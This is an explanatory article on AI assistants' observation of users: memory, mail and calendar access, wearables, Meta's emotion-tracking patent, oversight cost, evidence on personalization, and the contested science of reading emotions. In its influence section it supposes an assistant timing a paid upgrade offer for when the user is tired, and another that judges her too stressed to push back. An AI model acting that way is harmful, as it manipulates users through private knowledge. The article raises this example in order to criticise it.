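# How much should an AI assistant observe about its user?

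## What can an AI assistant observe about its user?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person who types or talks to it in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. When these chatbots first appeared, they could observe little more than the current conversation. As of late 2026, the main ones also remember earlier conversations, some can read a user's mail and calendar, and companies are working on wearables that would take in sight and sound all day.

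An *observation channel* is any route by which information about the user reaches the assistant. More channels allow more *personalization*, which means changing an answer or action because of what the assistant knows about the user. But a person's worries, moods and habits also reveal what would sway them, and when. An assistant that acts on a lot of private knowledge is also harder for anyone else to check.

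### One person on one day

On a Tuesday evening, Ines, a hypothetical bookkeeper, asks an assistant to help her write to her manager asking for Friday off.

A chat-only assistant can observe its user's request, the wording and the time of day. It can probably also observe the user's approximate location. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini always collects location data, which by default is a general area based on the user's IP address or the home or work address in their account. These details are enough for the assistant to write a polite, generic email.

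An assistant with memory and access to her accounts can see much more. She told it in March that her father was ill. Her calendar shows a report due on Thursday and a hospital appointment on Friday. Her mailbox has a message in which her manager turned down a colleague's request for leave. So the assistant can suggest that she offer to finish the report early, and it can send the email itself.

If she also wears a watch, and glasses with a microphone, the assistant can tell that she had four and a half hours of broken sleep, that her pulse was raised through the afternoon, and that her lunch with her brother was tense. It also has a record of everything he said. It could use this information to advise her to leave the email until morning, but it might also conclude that she is too tired and stressed to argue with a suggestion.

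Even this assistant does not know why she slept badly. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case, in which an older adult misses a dose of medicine. The missed dose alone does not show whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or refused it. A reminder suits someone who forgot but is almost useless for someone who refused. More channels give an assistant more evidence, but it still has to work out what the evidence means.

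### From written notes to nerve signals

*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of personal assistant whose user decides what it may observe. It sorts observation channels into four phases, from deliberate reports to signals from the nervous system. The phases are rough positions along a range, and one product can fit several of them.

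An assistant can rely on the user to write or say what matters. These reports capture intentions directly, but they take effort and leave gaps. For example, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines ChatGPT's saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked it to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. Gaps appeared in Organizm, a prototype that one member of Talebirad's team used for the first half of 2026. It relied mainly on daily logs, which fell from 24 in January to 9 in February before rising to 31 in May.

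In the second phase, the assistant automatically reads calendars, messages, health data or screen activity, with no extra effort from the user. These traces are evidence of what a person did, which may not match what they planned or said. They also tend to reveal more than the person meant to share.

Ordinary users can already switch on features that let an assistant draw on their past chats and, in some cases, their data in other apps. ChatGPT can use past chats as well as saved memories, so someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when asking what to have for lunch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a summary page that sorts what ChatGPT knows about a user under headings such as work, hobbies, travel and education. Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, an announcement from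 August 2026, describes how the voice version of Gemini draws on past conversations, Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, so that a user can ask for the name of a restaurant from last summer's trip to New York.

Personal agents, which act on the user's behalf as well as answering questions, need this second kind of channel most. Google's agent is Gemini Spark, renamed Tasks in Gemini by October 2026. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, it can search a mailbox, draft replies, move meetings and edit files, and it uses information from past chats, location and websites where the user is signed in. In July, Google opened it to AI Pro subscribers in the United States and to subscribers of the more expensive AI Ultra plan in most of the world, except the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More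 people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*).

People also build such agents for themselves. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are open-source programs that run on the user's own hardware or a cheap rented server and connect to mail, calendar and files. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK describes the OpenClaw setup of Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out forgotten groceries. One part scans food barcodes and tracks expiry dates. Another reads his Gmail and summarises the previous day's important messages, and a third vacuums particular rooms when he asks.

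The third phase is continuous recording by cameras and microphones. Researchers explored this years ago with wearable cameras and "lifelogging" systems, which aimed to record a person's days as an aid to memory. The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes prototype glasses that could take a photo every few seconds and sample audio throughout the day. Meta internally calls this "super-sensing". Continuous capture also records people like Ines's brother, and as Talebirad and colleagues point out, the wearer cannot consent on their behalf.

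The last category is neural signals, which few products collect. In laboratories, researchers have decoded the attempted speech of a participant with paralysis, a small vocabulary of inner speech, and the general meaning of speech that people heard or imagined. Talebirad and colleagues caution that none of this amounts to open access to thought. The nearest consumer device is a wristband. Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), in force since September 24, covers wrist devices that let the wearer control AI glasses with hand gestures. Wristbands of this type generally detect electrical activity in the muscles, which is evidence of what the hand is doing, not of what the wearer is thinking.

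### The Meta filing

A patent application from Meta, US 2026/0182881, describes an assistant that would combine many of these channels. Meta filed it on December 16, 2025, and it was published on July 2, 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026). The application belongs to *affective computing*, the design of systems that detect, interpret or respond to human emotion.

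Meta has applied for a patent on an AI device that tracks users' emotions, but it has announced no product based on the application. News coverage made this sound more settled than it is. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* describes a system that records a user's voice and surroundings all day. The Hacker News (2026) went through the patent claims and found that some versions would listen all day, while others would check in only at set times.

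The system described in the filing would record speech through glasses, a phone, a watch, headphones or a home speaker. A model would label each stretch of speech with an emotion, using the words as well as the tone, the pace, a sigh or a laugh. The system would attach each reading to the time, the place and what the user was doing, then summarize the readings over a day or a month. One sample readout is "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." The same profile could also use pupil size, blink rate, screen time and the posts a user likes.

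Meta presents this partly as a fitness coach that eases off when the wearer sounds tired. But the filing's three independent claims, which define the patent's broadest scope, cover emotional analysis by itself. Workouts appear only in narrower claims that depend on those three. The filing describes its purpose as "continuous emotional monitoring on everyday devices" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026).

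A much narrower precedent reached the market in 2020, when Amazon gave its Halo wearable a feature called Tone, which used the pitch and pace of wearers' speech to judge how they came across. The phone processed the voice samples and then deleted them. Amazon closed the whole Halo line in 2023 without linking the decision to privacy. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists patent filings by companies besides Meta, including Microsoft on expressions and body language in meetings, and Amazon and Nvidia on emotion in audio. Such filings are decent evidence of which signals companies consider worth having, but weak evidence of what they will sell, and how well machines can read emotion at all is seriously disputed.

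### Five acts

It helps to separate five acts that arguments about these products often group together as "what the assistant knows": collecting a signal, drawing an inference from it, storing either one, using it in an answer, and passing it to someone else. Ines's watch collects her sleep times, and the assistant infers that she is under strain. It may store that conclusion, soften the wording of her email because of it, and pass it to a clinic's website while booking an appointment.

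Here, an *inference* is a conclusion about the user that the assistant draws from what it observed and that the user did not state. Talebirad and colleagues give the example of sleep data, which a person may willingly share without expecting the system to infer a health condition from it. They argue that permission to collect a signal should not count as permission to draw every conclusion the signal allows, and that a stored conclusion deserves the same protection as the data behind it. That seems right, if only because a leaked guess about a diagnosis can do more harm than leaked sleep data.

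The information an assistant uses in its answers can differ from the information its provider stores. With permission, Gemini can use a phone's precise location to find the closest coffee shop, but Google saves the location with the user's activity only as an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. In ChatGPT, a user can mark an item in the memory summary "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source.

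Of the things an assistant does with users' information, passing it on is the one they are least likely to see. Google warns that Spark can share names, contact details, files and preferences with the sites it visits while browsing for a user. People may also see the information. Google's human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, and the company keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the activity. Fortune (2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that workers in Kenya viewed intimate footage from users' Meta glasses while reviewing it to help train AI models.

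A promise about one act therefore does not limit the other four. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads. This limits how Google uses the chats but not how long it keeps them, which is 18 months by default. Meta has given an assurance that it will not store raw footage from the super-sensing glasses, but it could still keep whatever the software extracts from that footage.

### Influence and oversight

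An assistant sometimes uses what it knows about a user to change their mind. *Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether or not the change benefits them. If the assistant gives Ines reasons to tell her manager about her father, and she agrees, it has persuaded her. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement by exploiting a weakness or hiding its purpose. If the assistant notices that Ines spends more after a bad night and waits for one before offering her a paid upgrade, it is manipulating her, even if everything in the offer is true.

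Ines's reaction at the time is a poor guide to which of these has happened. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish *immediate approval*, the user's rating of an action when it happens, from *reflective benefit*, the user's judgement once the consequences are known. Ines may thank the assistant on Tuesday for an email she regrets by Thursday, and the assistant may never learn about the regret.

An assistant therefore needs *oversight*, which means that people outside the system can see what it does and correct it. Three parties can provide this. A user can check what the assistant has stored, as Ines might by opening her memory summary and fixing a wrong entry. The *provider*, the company that runs the assistant and decides what it is trained to do, can have staff review a sample of chats. Outsiders such as researchers and regulators can test the product or demand records. Ines sees only her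 own conversations. The provider can compare millions of them, but it also earns money from the product. Outsiders depend largely on the access that users and the provider give them.

*Oversight cost* is the loss of that ability, or the added effort and intrusion needed to keep it, when the assistant observes more. To judge the chat-only assistant's reply to Ines, a reviewer needs to read one request and one email. To judge the reply of the assistant with the watch and glasses, the reviewer may need to know about Ines's father's illness, her manager's messages, her sleep record and what her brother said at lunch. Unless someone reads all of that, nobody can tell whether the advice was good. It also becomes harder for users to supervise the assistant themselves. Google tells Spark users that their active supervision is the most important protection they have, but also warns that they may not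 be able to stop a mistake if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

Ines could add the calendar this month and the watch next month, and perhaps never add the glasses. Each channel would help somewhat but also have drawbacks, some of them for her brother or whoever later has to check the assistant's work. Which added observations are worth the drawbacks, and who decides?

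## How much does observing the user improve the help?

Adding an observation channel is worth the drawbacks only if it makes the help noticeably better. In theory, an assistant's observations of a person firmly limit how closely it can tailor its help to them. Measured gains range from large to none, and many studies don't separate the effect of observing people from the effect of prompting them or holding them accountable.

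### The information ceiling

Talebirad and colleagues express the limit in a short formula. Call the user's current situation S. For Ines, it includes her father's illness, Thursday's deadline and how tired she is. Call everything the assistant has received H, its information history: her request, earlier chats, calendar entries, sensor readings, and any summaries of these. Call what the assistant does A. Then:

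I(S;A) ≤ I(S;H)

The letter I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Unrelated things have zero mutual information. The left side of the formula measures how much the assistant's actions vary with the user's situation, and the right side measures how much the history reveals about that situation.

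The assistant chooses A using only H and general knowledge that does not depend on this particular user, so A adds no information about S for anyone who already has H. The information that H and A together give about S is therefore I(S;H). It also equals I(S;A) plus whatever information H adds once A is known. That added information cannot be negative, so I(S;A) cannot exceed I(S;H). This result is called the data processing inequality.

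A better model can get closer to the ceiling. It might notice that Ines's message is curt and arrived at 11 p.m., and infer that she is tired, but the evidence was already in H. If nothing in H bears on the date of the hospital appointment, no model can work it out, however capable. The model can only guess from what is common among people, and it would make the same guess for anyone with the same history. Only a new observation raises the ceiling. The user's own words count as observations, so asking Ines whether she is tired can also raise the ceiling, perhaps more cheaply than a watch.

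The formula does not guarantee that the help will be useful. An assistant that began every reply by stating how many hours Ines had slept would be responding to her situation without helping her. The formula also does not show that a particular assistant is limited by too little observation, since the assistant may be making poor use of the information it already has.

### What a sensor is worth

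An invented example shows how to put a value on a sensor. Ines has to choose a pension plan, and her assistant can present the choice this evening or wait until morning. She is alert on 70% of evenings and tired on the other 30%. Deciding this evening is worth +10 points to her if she is alert and −10 if she is tired. Waiting is worth +5 either way.

Without a sensor, deciding tonight is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, so the assistant should always wait, which is worth 5. With a perfect sensor, it can decide on evenings when the user is alert and wait on the others, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 points.

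Suppose instead that the sensor is right 80% of the time, whether or not she is alert. It reads "alert" on 62% of evenings, correctly on 56% and wrongly on 6%. The assistant goes ahead on those evenings and waits on the other 38%. The average is 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 10 + 0.38 × 5 = 6.9.

| Sensor | Information about Ines's state (bits) | Average value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0 |
| 55% accurate | less than 0.01 | 5.0 |
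| 80% accurate | 0.24 | 6.9 |
| 90% accurate | 0.46 | 7.7 |
| Perfect | 0.88 | 8.5 |

The 80% sensor supplies only about a quarter of the missing information but more than half of the possible gain. The 55% sensor supplies a little information but no gain, because a reading has value only if it changes what the assistant does. Even when this sensor reads "alert", the chance that Ines is alert is 74%, and deciding tonight beats waiting only above 75%, so the assistant waits whatever the reading.

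Adding a second 80% sensor, with errors independent of the first one's, raises the average by only 0.16 points. The two disagree on 32% of evenings, and their readings then cancel out, so the assistant waits, as it would with no sensors. A third sensor breaks those ties and adds another 0.61 points. A new sensor can therefore add more than the one before it, but no number of sensors can add more than 3.5 points to the original 5. Real sensors also tend to share errors. A pair of glasses adds little to a watch if both mistake a quiet evening for a tired one.

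We can measure the drawbacks in the same points. If keeping her pulse private is worth 2 points to Ines, she should decline the 80% sensor, because it gains her only 1.9.

### Keeping track of progress

Many experiments show that observation can help people, but in them people mostly observed themselves. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 studies with 19,951 participants. Each study randomly assigned some people to a program that encouraged them to track their progress toward a goal, such as losing weight or controlling blood pressure, and others to a comparison group.

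The programs greatly increased tracking and modestly improved results. The average effect on reaching the goal was 0.40 standard deviations, between the conventional marks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, and a statistical correction for this cut the estimate to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think the correction goes too far, because it can underestimate effects when studies differ as much as these did. The larger studies alone gave 0.33. Overall, the benefit seems small but real.

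An assistant might not produce the same benefit by doing the tracking itself. Effects were larger when people reported their results to someone (0.47) or monitored themselves in public (0.55) than when they did so privately (0.19), so part of the gain may come from accountability, which silent observation by software might not provide.

The effect also depended on what people tracked. Tracking a behavior, such as snacking, had a large effect on behavior (0.79) but no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14). Tracking outcomes changed outcomes but did not reliably change behavior. Tracking can even backfire. In one study the review describes, people who monitored their sun exposure with a UV meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one.

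### Prompts timed by sensors

Some health apps use data from a phone, a wearable or the user's own reports to decide when to send a prompt and what to put in it, a method called a *just-in-time adaptive intervention*. HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, used sensor data to tailor its suggestions and sent none while the user was already walking, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of its data.

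*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) tested the HeartSteps app with 44 adults over six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent either a tailored suggestion or nothing. A suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by 14%, or about 35 steps, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). The effect was 66% at the start of the study and then faded. Suggestions to walk raised steps by 24% on average, while suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect. These results show that tailored prompts can get people moving, at least for a while, but not how much the tailoring contributed, because the trial didn't include untailored prompts.

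*Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies with 6,939 participants. Only four randomized trials reported step counts in enough detail to combine. The average gain across those four was 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −79 to 1,147, so the true average could be zero.

Those four trials used very different comparison groups. In a trial with 39 participants, the gain was 1,327 steps a day over people who watched an educational video. In two others, the gains were 489 and 371 steps over people who had Fitbits and other self-tracking tools. In the fourth, the adaptive version did worse than an app that only counted steps, by 202 steps, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

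Yang and colleagues warn that adaptive prompts may add little to simpler, cheaper apps. They may be right, but the step counts support this less strongly than their discussion suggests. They group the 489-step trial with comparisons against usual care or no intervention, although their own list of studies shows that that trial's comparison group had a Fitbit and a blood pressure monitor.

Two small studies in the review come closer to measuring the effect of observation itself, because both groups in each study received messages. In a Dutch trial with 20 adults, adaptive reminders did not lead to significantly more running and walking than reminders at random times. Among 58 office workers in Qatar, the rate of breaks from sitting was 53.2% with context-aware messages and 19.9% with static ones, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups.

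Results for other health problems are just as uneven. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of similar apps, describes a trial in which tailored messages increased vegetable consumption more than self-tracking did. In another, smokers who received tailored messages were no more likely to quit than those who received untailored messages or usual care. *The Use of Sensors to Detect Anxiety for In-the-Moment Intervention* reports that stress or anxiety improved in four of five randomized trials. In one, employees who used a sensor with a mindfulness app had 28.2% fewer anxious days than people on a waiting list, but the mindfulness exercises might have achieved that without the sensor.

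### Warnings for tired drivers

Observation is likely to help drivers because drowsy people judge poorly when they will fall asleep, and the right response is usually obvious. Between 2011 and 2015, an Australian freight company used cameras in its trucks to detect drowsiness from drivers' eyelids and head position. At first the system only recorded, without alerting the driver. Later it sounded an alarm and shook the seat. Finally, staff at a monitoring center also alerted the company, which could talk to the driver and recommend a break.

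Fatigue events per hour driven (episodes of drowsiness, not crashes) fell by 66% with the alarms alone and by 94% once the company also received alerts. The cameras ran in all three periods, so the improvement came from what people did with the observations. But the company also had other fatigue programs, and trucks were not randomly assigned to the periods.

The benefits were smaller in a simulator experiment with 48 drivers. Drivers who received drowsiness alerts at night held their lane position and speed more steadily than drivers without alerts, but they left their lane because of drowsiness only marginally less often.

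Ordinary drivers seem to tolerate a lot of mistaken warnings. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 owners of cars with a driver-facing camera. Of those who had received a drowsiness alert in the past month, 81% said they had received one when they were not drowsy, and 12% said they had received one when they were about to fall asleep. Still, 70% of all respondents wanted the system again, and about 19% believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, so the respondents may be unusually keen on the system.

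### Language models with and without context

The most relevant recent experiment on AI assistants is in *Deep Personalization* (2026), by Shao, Bian and colleagues. They built Coco, a desktop assistant that observes the screen and decides when to offer help without being asked. To test it, they had a language model play four kinds of user, from one who wanted as much automation as possible to one who wanted help only when stuck. In existing recordings of computer tasks, the model labeled the moments when each user would welcome an offer.

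The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system catches more of the right moments and interrupts at fewer of the wrong ones. Three models scored between 0.12 and 0.19 with no information about the user, and between 0.27 and 0.39 when given the exact description of the simulated user.

Coco also adapted to feedback and kept a history of what it had observed. When the researchers removed the history, scores fell for all three models under both methods of adaptation. The largest drop was from 0.46 to 0.29, and the smallest was from 0.32 to 0.30.

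These averages combine very different results for different users. For the smallest model, the exact description raised the score for an "eager hands-on" user from 0.14 to 0.73 but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.31 for the user who wanted help only when stuck. Adaptation also made the assistant more intrusive. With the better of the two methods, the same model's false-alarm rate rose from under 5% to about 25%, which Shao and colleagues describe as a slight increase.

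Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week. An approximate F1 score, based on their ratings, dismissals and requests for help, rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The increase is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and users may have wanted help at times without asking for it.

Ratings can also rise when the help has not improved. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that took a randomly chosen side. People whose opinion the chatbot happened to share rated it as more competent and trustworthy. If we judge personalization by user satisfaction, we could therefore mistake agreement for better help. The week-long trial of Coco has this limitation because it measured only immediate approval, not reflective benefit.

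### Why returns diminish

Observing more about a user often gives an assistant information it could already work out. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) removed inputs from a model that predicts a user's state of mind during a conversation, without retraining the model. Removing only the task, the personality scores or the communication style made little difference. Removing the whole user profile lowered one accuracy measure from 77.6% to 72.5%. Removing both the profile and the task, leaving only the conversation, caused larger losses.

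A few well-chosen signals can provide much of the benefit of observing the user. *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide* (2025) tested an assistant that guides people through physical tasks using augmented reality. The assistant's performance fell most when it lost data on the user's hand movements. When it had only one input, it did best with either the hand data or the current step of the task.

But the best signal for one question may be of little use for another. *FileGram* (2026) built three kinds of memory from records of how people handled their computer files. Removing the memory of people's procedures lowered accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, while separately removing the other two lowered it by 5.5 and 4.2 points. Each removal lowered accuracy most on the questions designed to test that kind of memory.

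An assistant can do worse with irrelevant information about its user than with none. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested how well models predict people's beliefs and trades from their past activity. A profile drawn from the person's own history substantially reduced errors in predicting beliefs, compared with no profile or a random person's profile. When models predicted the size of trades, random or mismatched profiles could produce large errors, and selected past examples did not consistently work as well as the person's direct history.

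Facts about a user also go out of date. If Ines's father has recovered since March, an assistant that still allows for his illness in what it writes will be solving a problem she no longer has. The assistant has more history than it did in March, but part of it is now misleading. Errors of this kind are a known problem with chatbot memory.

Even accurate and relevant facts don't help if the assistant cannot find them. Shao and colleagues tested models on questions about long conversation histories, with and without a memory system that summarized the history and searched it. On the longest histories, the memory system raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 38% to 83%. On a test with conversations short enough for the model to read in full, the memory system lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%, probably because the summaries left out details needed to answer the questions.

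Talebirad and colleagues note that an assistant has to compress a long history for the task at hand, but a summary made for one purpose can leave out what another requires. A summary of Ines's work commitments might omit the hospital appointment, the only entry that explains why she wants Friday off. They suggest keeping the original records accessible where the user allows it. This preserves the evidence but also means keeping more private data.

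### The experiment still to run

To find out how much each channel helps, Talebirad and colleagues propose keeping the model, its tools and its instructions the same and changing only what it knows about the user. Participants would supply real tasks in scheduling, prioritizing, planning and forecasting, with results that researchers could check. The assistant would attempt every task under five conditions:

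- no personal information
- a fixed profile
- recent notes written by the user
- calendar entries or other records of behavior
- the profile, notes and records together

Longer prompts can change a model's answers whatever they contain, so the researchers would match prompt lengths where possible and add a control with irrelevant text. Where a task needed human judgment, raters would see the task and the answer but not the information used to produce it. The researchers would also trace each claim in an answer to its source, to distinguish correct inferences about the user from facts the assistant had copied.

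Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Shao and colleagues come closest. They compared the same models with and without information about the user, but that information came only from the screen, and simulated users supplied the labels. *BehaviorBench* uses records of real behavior and includes the important comparison with a random person's profile. But it measures how well a model predicts people, and a model could predict Ines's choice of pension perfectly without helping her choose a better one.

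The HeartSteps trial suggests a practical way to measure the benefit of observation with real users. For each request, an assistant could decide at random whether to consult each channel its user had already agreed to share, such as the calendar or sleep data. Researchers could ask the user a week later how the advice had turned out. Over enough requests, this would give an estimate of how much each channel helps with each kind of task, and would show whether the benefit lasts beyond the first few weeks.

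## How well can AI read emotions and states of mind?

The pension example assumed a sensor that could tell whether Ines was alert or tired 80% of the time. Real systems for reading emotion have scored anywhere from no better than guessing to 99%. Much of that range comes from how researchers decide the right answer. Some ask people what they felt, some ask onlookers, and some assume that anyone watching a comedy clip is amused.

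### From the piano teacher to the language model

Rosalind Picard's 1995 MIT Media Laboratory report, *Affective Computing*, gave the field its name. Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that would offer harder exercises to an interested pupil and slow down for a frustrated one.

Picard cautioned that nobody can observe another person's emotional state directly, only its expression in the face, voice or body. She therefore used "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for a machine measuring behavior that probably goes with a certain emotion. She sketched this as a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for inferring something unseen from its observable effects. In her example, a person is in a state of interest, distress or joy. Each state makes certain tones of voice more or less likely, and the person moves between states with certain probabilities. Given a series of voice measurements,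 an algorithm finds the sequence of states that best explains them.

Picard also argued that a computer needs to learn only its owner's signals, and that a machine that reads emotions should show people what it reads. She was relaxed about the risks, writing that the worst that could come of recognizing and inducing emotions "might be emotion manipulation for malicious purposes", and that films, marketing and politics already manipulated emotions.

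Early systems worked under easy conditions. Healey and Picard (1998), in *Digital Processing of Affective Signals*, classified emotions from four bodily signals, including skin conductivity and breathing, but their user expressed each emotion on purpose. In 2009 Picard co-founded Affectiva, which sold software for analyzing faces and voices. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, write that researchers now build these systems on large language models, whose general knowledge helps them interpret words, voice and face together.

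### From a pulse to a feeling

The steps are much the same for every model. A device records a signal, software reduces it to features, people attach labels to examples, and a model learns which features go with which labels. The model can then label a new recording with an inferred state.

*From Stress to Affect* (Hagos, Aryal and Burge, 2026) reports that its best model classified 2.5-second segments of sensor data as baseline, stress or amusement with 99% accuracy. The data came from 15 people who wore a wristband and a chest sensor while they rested, took a stress test and watched comedy clips. The sensors recorded signals including pulse, breathing, skin temperature and movement. The researchers labelled each segment according to the part of the session it came from. They tested the models on each person in turn after training them on the other 14.

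That model could almost always identify which part of the session a person was in, but this isn't quite the same as identifying how they felt, since some people enjoy a challenge and comedy doesn't amuse everyone. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, argue that models built this way often learn to recognize the stimulus instead of the experience. *FEEL* (2026), which compared physiological models across different kinds of label, supports their argument. Models trained on stimulus labels did poorly on people's own reports and on experts' judgments.

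### Do faces show what people feel?

The argument over labels is oldest and most heated for faces. In the 1960s the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began testing the idea that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have an expression that people everywhere recognize. Ekman pursued the idea for decades, including in remote regions, according to Paul Ekman Group's *The Passing of Dr. Paul Ekman* (2025). The best-known evidence comes from showing people pictures of faces. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites a study covering 27 countries, in which participants agreed significantly about which emotion went with which face.

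People can agree on which emotion a photographed face shows and all be wrong about what the person felt. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) therefore examined what people's faces do when they feel an emotion. For a scowl to identify anger, it has to be reliable, meaning angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning people who aren't angry rarely do.

The review found that facial expressions indicate emotions better than chance, but not reliably enough to diagnose one. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies, the predicted expression appeared in an average of 19% of emotional episodes. In one study of judo, only 8 of 55 winners gave the smile with crinkled eyes that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Most studies did not report how often an expression appeared without the emotion, which is the information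 most needed to judge whether a machine can infer anger from a scowl. Bodily changes don't reliably identify an emotion either. In anger, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions.

Context changes what a face seems to mean. *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams that is easy to misread without the full photograph, which shows her triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that even actors working from detailed scenarios portrayed only three emotions, fear, happiness and surprise, with moderate consistency.

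Researchers who think facial expressions reliably signal emotions say critics demand too strong a link between the two. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its complete expression was 0.13, or 0.23 with partial expressions included. The intensity of the feeling and the intensity of the expression correlated at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions don't reliably come with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses, because the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It also argued that including some of the studies Durán and Fernández-Dols left out would make the association stronger.

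Other defenders have changed the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but argue that voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body also carry emotional signals. Newer evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. MindBlog's *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020) includes the abstract of a study, led by Alan Cowen, that used machine learning to link facial expressions to social situations. The study did not link the expressions directly to feelings.

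The 0.30 correlation partly supports both sides. It is respectable evidence that feelings and facial expressions go together, but one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, so an assistant that judged Ines's mood from her face alone would often be wrong.

In a much larger study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. Cowen works at Hume AI, which sells emotion-reading software. When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who watched a video, they could predict the average reported feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. From a single face, the correlations with the average viewer's feelings were only 0.26 and 0.14. The single-face figures don't directly measure how well someone's feelings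 can be read from their face, because the researchers compared each face with other people's reports. They also asked participants to use their faces expressively, which people alone with a laptop seldom do.

The study also found that people in Japan showed many emotions, including joy and disgust, with much less intense facial movements than people in North America and Europe. A model trained on one group did worse on the other until the researchers adjusted for each group's typical intensity. Without that adjustment, an assistant could mistake a reserved user for an unhappy one. The way people perceive emotions may differ even more across cultures. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that emotion perception is universal.

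### Matching onlookers is easier than matching feelings

Most recent tests of multimodal language models, which take in images or sound as well as text, measure agreement with human raters. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested 20 models on photographs of faces. Four got more than 60% right overall, and on the harder sets the best got only about 50%. Most models recognized happiness more than 80% of the time, but nearly all failed on contempt. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized it 20% of the time.

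No model's recognition score reached 40% on *MME-Emotion* (2025), a broader benchmark. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) found that general models performed worse than specialized ones. Later models probably match the raters better.

AI models already outscore the average person on the well-known Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which test takers see the eye region of a posed face and choose the word that describes the person's state of mind. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) found this on both the original test and a multiracial version. Groups of people who pooled their answers beat the models, and people and models combined did best. A high score shows agreement with the test's answer key, but the test doesn't measure what the people in the photographs felt.

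Context helps AI read emotions, but the size of the improvement is easy to exaggerate. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) had Gemini 2.5 describe the emotions of people making bird feeders with a robot's help. Its descriptions scored 0.86 for similarity in meaning to those of human observers, where 1 is identical. An older system that combined a face classifier with an object detector scored 0.77 with output as bare as "neutral person, scissors, chair", so a score of 0.86 doesn't mean Gemini was right 86% of the time. When Gemini had to pick a single emotion word, its advantage over the older system was not statistically significant. The older system, however, tended to be too negative where observers saw focus or contentment.

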